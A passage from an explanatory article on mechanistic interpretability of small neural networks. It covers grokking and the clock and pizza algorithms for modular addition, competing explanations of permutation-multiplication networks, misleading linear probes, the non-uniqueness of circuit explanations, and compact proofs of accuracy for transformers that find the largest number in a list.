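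A formula can fit a network well even if the network relies on the part that the formula misses, so Nanda and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the computation. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Removing any single key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the discarded part was mostly noise. They also split the neurons' activations into the part along the ten predicted directions and the remainder. Keeping only the ten directions halved the loss, while keeping only the remainder raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability. In the four networks trained from other starting points, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

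This evidence is unusually complete, but Nanda and colleagues could not explain how the MLP's ReLU neurons turned its known inputs into its known outputs.

### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the final mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed from the logits. Removing them should disrupt answers computed by rotation but not memorised answers, because memorisation uses all frequencies.

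The two measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation, up to step 1,400.** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. The network gets the training pairs right without the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, steps 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat, so the same correct answers come increasingly from the key frequencies. Restricted loss begins to fall. Test loss does not move.
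- **Cleanup, steps 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss suddenly drops. So does the total size of the weights, as weight decay removes what the network had memorised.

The sudden jump in test accuracy therefore comes after most of the gradual change in the network. The rotation mechanism is in place before the jump, but the memorised part interferes with it on unseen pairs.

Calculating these measures as defined requires the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention that one could instead compute the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest, but they had no way to predict when the jump would come. Barez and colleagues describe later work by Varma and co-workers, who treat grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, which differ in how efficiently they use weight. From this account, they predicted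 two further effects, which experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", the late improvement stops short of full accuracy.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues checked other networks and found that every one that had generalised under weight decay used some version of the rotation method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small design change could lead to a different method. They call the rotation method the clock, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way. In one network that added modulo 59, they held attention constant, so the MLP received only the average of the two embeddings and attention could not multiply anything.

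The average of two points on a circle is their midpoint. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 6 lies 0.22 from the centre at an angle of 231.4 degrees. The pair (1, 1) also sums to 2, and its midpoint lies on the circle at 51.4 degrees, in the opposite direction from the centre. All pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network has to compute which line the midpoint is closest to, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

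It can do so by doubling the angle. Both 51.4 and 231.4 degrees become 102.9 degrees when doubled, which is the position of 2. This requires no multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, as in the XOR network that computes a distance. The resulting logits are

logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, and the second is the clock's formula. The first factor makes the pizza unreliable for numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle. For 3 and 6, it reduces the margin at k = 1 from 0.38 to 0.08.

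Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. The table compares the constant-attention network with an ordinary one.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares how small changes to a's embedding and to b's embedding affect a logit. If the network only averages the two embeddings, the effects must be identical. Distance irrelevance is near 0 when the difference a − b determines the logit of the correct answer, and near 1 when the difference does not affect it. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

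They then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, and networks with strong attention learned the clock algorithm. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved towards stronger attention as the networks got wider. All of these networks had perfect accuracy on the validation pairs.

The comparison covers only networks whose embeddings form circles. Such networks made up 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks had embeddings that formed lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to analyze later.

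### Inside the MLP

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the hole in the middle for networks with constant attention. They found that each neuron has a main frequency and a phase φ, the amount by which its wave is shifted. The weights from the neuron to the logits form a wave as well, and its phase is almost exactly 2φ. Apart from the distance factor, the neurons of one frequency therefore contribute a sum of terms of the form

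ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ)

The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become an integral over φ, and this integral has an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

To see why, let θ be w(a+b)/2 + φ and D be w(a+b−c). The second factor becomes cos(2θ − D), which equals cos 2θ cos D + sin 2θ sin D. The sine term integrates to zero over a full circle because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ. This leaves cos D times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the half-circle where cos θ is positive, and that integral is ⅔.

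The MLP thus does numerical integration, estimating the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this estimate differs from the true integral by 3% to 5%, averaged over all inputs. They could prove only a much looser bound, 48% to 70%, from the weights without running every input.

The results were more mixed across 151 networks trained with different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Of those 100, 78 had the doubled phase at all key frequencies, and 54 passed a test for evenly spread phases. The account seems right for a typical network of this design, but many networks fit it only roughly.

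Yip and colleagues also found that the logits of their main network fitted the clock formula better than the pizza formula (98% of variance explained, against 86%), although the network had constant attention. They attribute this to a weaker wave that most neurons also carry, at twice their main frequency. Numbers on opposite sides of one circle coincide on a circle with double the frequency, so the weaker wave adds to the right logit exactly where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed these double-frequency circles, but thought that they contributed little by the end of training. A network's logits can therefore fit the clock formula better even when its neurons carry out the pizza method.

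### One algorithm or several

If two networks trained on the same data can use unrelated methods, researchers will have to reverse engineer each one from scratch. In two later papers, an overlapping group of researchers argues that the methods are closely related.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, for example, the remainders of a number from 0 to 90 modulo 7 and modulo 13 are enough to identify it. A remainder of 3 modulo 7 leaves 3, 10, 17 and so on, a remainder of 10 modulo 13 leaves 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a wave still narrows down the candidates. A wave of frequency 14 gives high scores to the right answer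 and to answers 8 or 16 away from it, and low scores to many others. McCracken and colleagues call such a high-scoring group an approximate coset. Each frequency selects a different group, and only the right answer is in all of them.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If a network uses m random frequencies at equal strength, the right logit beats every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

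m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 0.4. This is consistent with the three to five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks with the standard training set. The required number grows with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues observed the same growth in trained networks over a wide range of prime and composite moduli. One exception, which they could not explain, is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which uses all the frequencies. Adding either an embedding table or a second layer reduces them to a handful.

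In this scheme, the clock and pizza algorithms are two implementations of one template. This unifies them, but a template that covers both must omit the steps in which they differ.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that trained networks do not use the clock at all. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each type, and applied PCA to the inputs of all neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a filled disc. Midpoints produce this pattern, whereas a clock would put all the points on the rim. The two types were also similar across hundreds of newly trained networks. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, without adding them, had a different shape. Its points formed a torus, and the disc is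 a flattened projection of that torus.

The result makes it hard to argue that the two types of network do unrelated things in their first layer. The networks as wholes still differ, since Zhong and colleagues measured a gradient symmetricity of 33% in one type and 99% in the other. The new networks also trained on 90% of the pairs modulo 59, whereas Nanda and colleagues' main network trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and grokked. The evidence for the circles themselves is stronger, and they also appear outside transformers that read number symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network to do modular addition on pictures, and found grokking, periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

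### Where the frequencies come from, and how they multiply

None of this explains why gradient descent finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover Fourier features just because a network can add with them, and that earlier theory assumed the Fourier form from the start. It tries to derive the waves from the training data, using the largest terms in the gradient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron of a two-layer network. Which frequency comes to dominate depends on how strong each one happened to be at the start and how well its input and output phases were aligned, and weight decay then prunes the others.

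*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) presents an automatic method for finding a network's "core", a small set of directions in its activations that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. Schiffman applied the method to three two-layer transformers that add modulo 53, and compact cores appeared when the networks grokked, at around step 800. Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the core's activations for one number to those for the next, and found that the map consisted of rotations. This recovers the circles without assuming beforehand that the network uses waves.

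Schiffman kept training for 20,000 steps, and the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The number of rotations approached 26, the maximum modulo 53. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task hardly changed, so the extra ones were redundant copies of the same computation. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after grokking, the cores stayed small.

Weight decay favours solutions that use more frequencies because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the network needs a margin of M. A single frequency would need a strength of M, giving a penalty of M². If the network uses n equally useful frequencies, each needs a strength of M/n and the total penalty is M²/n. The penalty is therefore smallest when the network uses every available frequency. This is compatible with pruning inside neurons, since each neuron can specialise in one frequency while the network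 as a whole accumulates more of them.

The same reasoning led Schiffman to predict that the delay before grokking is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay and, for large moduli, to the modulus, because a larger modulus offers more frequencies. In experiments the delay varied with weight decay to the power −0.95, close to the predicted −1, and networks with moduli of 17 or less had not grokked after 50,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues had seen a similar pattern. Their network needed stronger weight decay to generalise with a modulus of 53, and it generalised immediately with a modulus of 401. They attributed this to the amount of training data, which grows with the square of the modulus when the training fraction is fixed.

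Schiffman recommends reducing weight decay soon after a network has learned its task, while the solution is still compact enough to study. It is unclear how generally solutions become less compact under continued weight decay. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 steps with weight decay throughout, and it still relied on five of 56 possible frequencies.

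## How a convincing explanation can be wrong

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a mathematical group, and researchers soon asked whether networks handle other groups in a similar way. In 2023, two teams reverse engineered networks of the same design, trained on the same group, and reached conflicting explanations. Both teams supported their explanations with measurements and with experiments inside the network. Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, cite the case as a reminder that even experts can disagree about what a network has learned.

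### Multiplying permutations

A permutation rearranges a set of objects. Three objects have six permutations. Each can be written as three digits, which give the new places of the objects in places 1, 2 and 3. The permutation 213 swaps the objects in the first two places, and 132 swaps those in the last two. The product ab of two permutations means carrying out b first and then a. If a is 213 and b is 132, ab moves the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1, so ab is 231. The product ba is 312, so the order matters, unlike in addition.

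The six permutations form a group. Multiplying any two gives one of the six, the placement of brackets in a longer product doesn't affect the result, one permutation, 123, changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Numbers modulo 113 have the same properties under addition.

The disputed networks multiply two permutations, a and b, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 ordered pairs. Each network has 128 hidden neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, then applies a ReLU. An output layer turns the activations into 120 logits.

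### The matrix explanation

*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. If three objects are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, every permutation of them is a rotation or reflection of the triangle. Each of these movements can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix, and multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for one movement followed by the other. Such a set of matrices is called a representation of the group.

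To test a candidate answer c, the network would multiply the matrices of a, b and the inverse of c, then add up the diagonal entries of the result to get its trace. The trace is 2 if c is right, because the three movements cancel out. Otherwise, it is 0 if the product is a reflection and −1 if it is a rotation. For modular addition, the matrices are all rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case of this method.

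The evidence looked strong. The main network used two representations: a four-dimensional version of the triangle, and the "sign", which is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and using only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Chughtai's team also extracted the matrix of the product ab from the neurons' activations almost perfectly. Deleting the directions that carried the four-dimensional product matrix raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 of a network that gives all 120 answers the same probability. Deleting the directions that carried only a's matrix or only b's did not change the loss.

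The explanation's weak point was the multiplication. Chughtai's team worked out how ReLU neurons can multiply signs, which are single numbers, but not how they multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

### The coset explanation

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, noticed that the numbers each neuron receives from a and from b took only a few distinct values. All the permutations that gave a neuron the same value belonged to one coset. A coset is the set you get by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) by one fixed permutation. For example, multiplying all the permutations that leave place 3 alone by a fixed permutation can give all the permutations that move the object in place 3 to place 1.

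A neuron can use cosets to test whether the product ab moves the object in place 3 to place 1. Permutation b moves the object from place 3 to some place k, and a moves the object from some place j to place 1, so the product makes the move exactly when j = k. Suppose the three places have the values 2, 0 and −2, and the neuron receives the value of j from a and minus the value of k from b. The sum is then 0 when the places match, and ±2 or ±4 when they don't. If the neuron is active, the product cannot make the move, so the output weights can penalise every candidate answer that does. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes those mismatches look like matches, but Stander and colleagues thought that further neurons with other values compensated for this. With five objects there are 25 combinations of starting place and end place, and testing all of them identifies the product.

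Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups. For most neurons, the variances within the cosets of the best-matching subgroup added up to less than a millionth of the total variance. Removing the neurons that fit no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

Stander and colleagues also explained how a network can produce logits that look like traces just by counting the objects that ab and c move to the same place. For three objects, this count is 3 if c is right and 1 or 0 if it is wrong, which is always the trace plus one. The same relation holds for five objects and the four-dimensional matrices. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except for the single-number sign representation.

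### Experiments that any explanation would pass

To confirm the coset explanation, Stander and colleagues used it to predict how certain changes would affect the networks, and all the predictions came true. Exchanging the two embedding tables should ruin the network, because the numbers from a and from b encode different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of both numbers should do no harm, because a sum of zero stays at zero, but reversing only one should be disastrous. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the neuron would then also respond to negative sums. Random noise that pushes the sums upwards should do more damage than noise that pushes them downwards.

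In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran the same experiments on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so a network cannot use cosets to add.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
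|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 99.88% |
| Noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects went in the same direction every time. Even taking the absolute value lowered the loss in both cases, an effect that Stander and colleagues had considered strange and specific to cosets. The experiments could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks that use a different method also pass. Running a planned test first on a network known to work differently would reveal this problem.

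### Combining the two explanations

According to Wu and colleagues, both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The triangle can illustrate Wu and colleagues' own explanation. Each permutation moves every corner to a corner, and each corner has a position along a chosen line through the centre. If the triangle has sides of length 4 and the line is parallel to one side, the positions are 2, 0 and −2, the values in the coset example. A neuron compares the position of a corner moved by a with the position of a corner moved by b.

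This explains what both teams saw. The position of a moved corner is a weighted sum of the entries in the permutation's matrix, so the weights seem to contain matrices. But with only three corners, the position takes only three values, one for each coset. For five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space.

The new explanation is more specific than either of the old ones. The coset explanation allows each neuron to have its own set of values, whereas Wu and colleagues require all the neurons in a set to measure along the same line, with one neuron for every pair of corners. In the three-object case, this means nine neurons. If the output weights are −1 for answers that make the neuron's move and ½ for the others, the right answer scores 4, two wrong answers score 1, and the remaining three score −2. These scores are the same for all 36 pairs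 of permutations, so checking one pair is enough. The negative sums need no extra neurons, because ReLU(s) is half of s plus half of |s|, and the s terms cancel when the nine contributions are added. This also explains why the absolute value lowers the loss, since it doubles the |s| term that remains.

The explanation also accounts for a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Networks learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, even though the two representations seemed equally complex. The smallest set of corners for the more common one has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has ten and needs 100.

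Wu and colleagues tested the explanations on 100 networks that multiply permutations of five objects, using them to prove lower bounds on accuracy. They built an idealised copy of each network that follows the explanation exactly. They then calculated how far ahead the right answer is in the copy for each pair of permutations, and a limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the copy's. If the lead for a pair is larger than this limit, the real network must get that pair right.

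| Method | Mean proven accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Corners, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Corners, the 55 networks that fit | 91.7% | – |
| Cosets | 0% | – |

The matrix explanation gave no useful bound either. Wu and colleagues don't treat the 0% bound as proof that the coset explanation is false. To derive a bound from that explanation, they had to assume the worst about everything it leaves open, and they may have been too pessimistic. A low bound may only mean that nobody has found a good proof, although a high one is strong evidence for an explanation.

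The bounds also revealed gaps in Wu and colleagues' own explanation. For about half the networks, the proven accuracy was close to zero. In many of these networks, they found that the neurons did not all measure along the same line, or that some pairs of corners had no neuron. The networks without a common line also tended to have higher losses and larger weights. All 100 networks matched both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, so checking only those descriptions would not have revealed that nearly half of the networks work in some other way.

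### Information the network does not use

Chughtai's team deleted the product matrices after finding them in the activations because finding a quantity inside a network does not show that the network uses it. A 2026 study shows how misleading such a discovery can be. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to extract single digits of numbers written in other bases. The input is a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30 and a digit position D, counted from the right starting at zero. The correct answer is

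⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. For example, to find digit 2 of 500 in base 7, divide 500 by 7² = 49 to get 10.2, round down to 10, and take the remainder on division by 7, which is 3. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on pairs of N and B that had not occurred together in training.

A network could follow the formula by calculating B^D, then the quotient N/B^D, then the rounded quotient and finally the remainder. Darade and Thorat searched for these quantities with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a layer's activations, fitted to predict a chosen quantity. At the position where the network reads D, probes explained nearly all the variance in B^D at the start of the network and 96% of the variance in the quotient two layers later. Probes predicted the final answer best at the output positions, near the end of the network. A person would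 do the calculation in the same order. A weighted sum of N, B and D themselves explained only 50% of the variance in the quotient, so the probes were not just picking up correlations with the input.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. They ran the network on one prompt, but replaced everything the output positions read from that position with what they would have read from it in a second prompt. If the output positions read the quotient there, the answer should change when the second prompt has a different N, B or D.

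| What differs in the second prompt | Answers that match the first prompt | Answers that match the second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions take only the value of D from D's position. The quotient is also present there, but it does not affect the answer by that route. A search for a smaller set of attention connections that could still solve the task supported this. With about 20% of the connections, the networks were right 93.4% of the time, and N, B and D followed mostly separate routes until they reached the output positions.

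The probe results were misleading partly because many of these quantities could be read before training, in some cases almost as well as afterwards. A network with random weights mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe can often find a useful combination. Darade and Thorat also suggest that, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, a calculation needed at the output may leave traces at other positions. Probing an untrained copy is an easy precaution, but only an intervention can show whether later parts of the network use what the probe finds.

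The network may still carry out something like the formula at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out how those positions combine N, B and D.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Interventions can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual criteria single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely, and they applied the same idea to explanations. To test it, they trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one.

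Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found 45,543 in total, or about 536 per circuit. Working in the opposite direction, they wrote down two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They accepted a match only if swapping activations between inputs always changed the output as the formula predicted. Both formulas passed, and together they had 159 different placements in the network.

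A neuron from another of their XOR networks shows how this can happen. Its activation is high when both inputs are 0, lower when exactly one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. A logic gate has only two values, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. The neuron is a gate for "not both" if the threshold is below the middle level, and a gate for "neither" if it is above. Either choice leads to a complete explanation of the network. If three values were allowed, the researcher could describe the neuron as counting ones, so some of the ambiguity comes from insisting on logic gates.

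Other explanations on the list hardly differ. One neuron in the same network receives a "not both" signal and a "neither" signal. The neuron could be computing "either signal is on" or "the first signal is on". These interpretations would give different outputs only if "neither" were on and "not both" were off, which is impossible. The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different explanations there are. But the search tied each gate to a single neuron, so it missed any gate that several neurons implement together.

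The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. No network had exactly one explanation when they started from circuits. Training a network to compute several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

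What to do about this depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists already accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The pragmatic view is harder to defend when the explanations make different predictions for untested inputs. The two hand-written XOR networks, one counting ones and the other measuring a distance, agree on all four clean inputs but make different errors on noisy ones.

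Stricter tests can reduce the number of candidate explanations. A circuit that computes XOR by itself may contribute little to the intact network, so a test could also require evidence that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing includes such a check, and Méloux and colleagues recommend the theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject an entirely different explanation merely because it involves one more neuron. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, as neuroscientists do. It is not yet known whether any of these measures would leave only one explanation.

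For some purposes the explanation doesn't have to be unique. The accuracy bounds that Wu and colleagues calculated are valid even if the explanation behind them is wrong. Their proof also covers the difference between the idealised copy and the real network, so a wrong explanation can only lower the bounds.

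## Proving a network's accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues obtained their accuracy bounds for group networks using a method called compact proofs. A compact proof establishes that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Checking the proof takes less computation than running the network on every input because the proof uses an explanation of how the network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and tried it on small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list.

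### What such a proof consists of

The proof uses a program that calculates a number b from a network's weights. A mathematical argument shows that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves that its accuracy is at least b. Gross and colleagues wrote the argument on paper, not in proof-checking software, and left rounding errors for later work.

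They judge a proof by its length and by the tightness of its bound. They approximate length by counting the arithmetic operations the program performs, because the argument is short by comparison. Length does not include the time people spend finding the explanation. Tightness is the bound b divided by the true accuracy.

A program that always returns zero is very short, but its bound is vacuous, meaning too low to be informative. The brute-force program runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. Between these extremes, running a perfect network on half the inputs proves that it is at least 50% accurate. This requires no understanding of the network, so an explanation deserves credit only if it gives a better bound for the same amount of computation.

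### Networks that find the largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues trained networks to output the largest of K whole numbers from 0 to 63. Most of the work used K = 4, the longest length for which it was feasible to check every possible list by brute force. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists. The networks are transformers with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average the networks got 99.92% of all lists right.

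From the last place in the list, the head attends to every number, giving more weight to larger ones. Adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to, so each number mainly raises its own logit. In the list 50, 47, 20, 3, the 50 gets about 40 times the weight of the 47 and about 98% of all the attention, and the network answers 50. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

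A direct route from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, has only a minor influence, as does each number's position in the list. Deleting the effect of position on attention changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### Checking fewer cases

The simplest compact proof uses the fact that each number in the list makes a separate contribution to the head's output. Take the list 50, 20, 30, 7 and any wrong answer. Each number pushes the network either towards 50 or towards the wrong answer, and the network scores 50 higher if the pushes towards 50 are stronger in total. One of the two middle numbers, 20 or 30, must be at least as bad for 50 as the other, so replacing the other with a copy of it can't help 50. Therefore, if the network is right on both 50, 20, 20, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7, it must also be right on 50, 20, 30, 7. The last number must stay the same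 because it affects how strongly the others push.

The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number and one other. It assumes the worst possible order for each combination, which leaves 178,816 cases. It calculates the tables of attention scores and outputs once, then looks values up in them instead of running the whole network for each case. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), compared with 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) for brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

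The saving in computation grows quickly with the length of the list. For K = 20 there are 64²⁰ lists, or about 10³⁶. Brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof still checks only combinations of three values. It took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4%, while sampling gave an estimate of about 99.5%. The bounds were 94.1% for K = 5 and 91.4% for K = 10.

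This proof uses very little understanding of the network, not even the fact that the head attends more to larger numbers. In an interview, the project's leader said that this first reduction needs only one insight, that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number (Filan, 2025, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*).

### Shorter proofs and what they require

A proof shorter than the cubic one can't check every combination of three values, so it has to use more of the mechanism. For example, numbers well below the maximum get little attention, so the program can assume the worst case for them as a group. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this approach left out the roughly 6.9% of lists in which another number is too close to the maximum.

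Another shortcut simplifies the table of attention scores, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Singular value decomposition splits the table into patterns ranked by strength, each made by multiplying one list of 64 numbers by another. Here the strongest pattern, which represents "larger numbers get more attention", is about 620 times as strong as the next. The program can use this pattern exactly and bound the effect of the rest.

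The bound also depends on how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the network contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always zero, but a program that takes the lowest value of each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by first moving the average effect of y from one part to the other. This raised the average bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

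They tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for K = 4. "Values left unexplained" is roughly how many numbers the program must take from the network because the explanation doesn't determine them.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
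| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Shorter than cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| With simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| With simplified table and cheapest limit on the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs both require and provide understanding. Proofs that leave fewer values unexplained are generally shorter, and the researchers failed to shorten the copying step, whose inner workings they did not understand. That step accounts for most of the length of all the shorter proofs, so simplifying the attention table does not shorten them overall. The claim that proofs provide understanding has less support, since Gross and colleagues acknowledge that theirs led to no qualitatively new insights.

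They also found that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. To test this, they compared different networks under the same proof strategy, so that proof length was not a factor. Bounds tended to be higher for networks whose attention tables were closer to a single pattern. Under the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness to a single pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds for K = 4, and 22% to 42% with longer lists or more possible values. The relationship is loose and holds only between proofs of the same kind. Across the whole table, bounds get worse as the proofs rely more on an understanding of the network, because every simplification discards some of what the network does.

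### Small errors that add up

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% in the table comes from noise. The attention table is the product of four matrices, and each matrix looks random once its strongest patterns are removed. In the most closely studied network, this noise changes the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. Adding 1 to a number raises its score by about 7, so the noise is almost harmless.

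However, the program has to multiply the four matrices together to find the figure of 1.85, and a shorter proof is meant to avoid that work. Multiplying three of them and putting a limit on the last step gives 5.67, which is still less than the effect of adding 1 to a number. Putting a limit on every step gives 97, so the program has to allow for the possibility that 30 gets more attention than 43 and can no longer prove that the network is right on most lists. Another quick method gives 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63.

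The limits are so loose because they ignore cancellation. Each entry in a product of matrices is a sum of many positive and negative terms. If 100 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1. A worst-case proof must allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 1, and this overestimate carries into the next multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

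In the interview with Filan, Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A complete explanation would have to describe the growth processes and show that no molecule in the body acts like a poison. Researchers usually look for the structure that produces a behaviour, but a proof must also rule out everything that could disrupt it. According to Gross, handling these errors takes up essentially all of the proofs for both the list networks and the group networks.

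### Larger and more complicated networks

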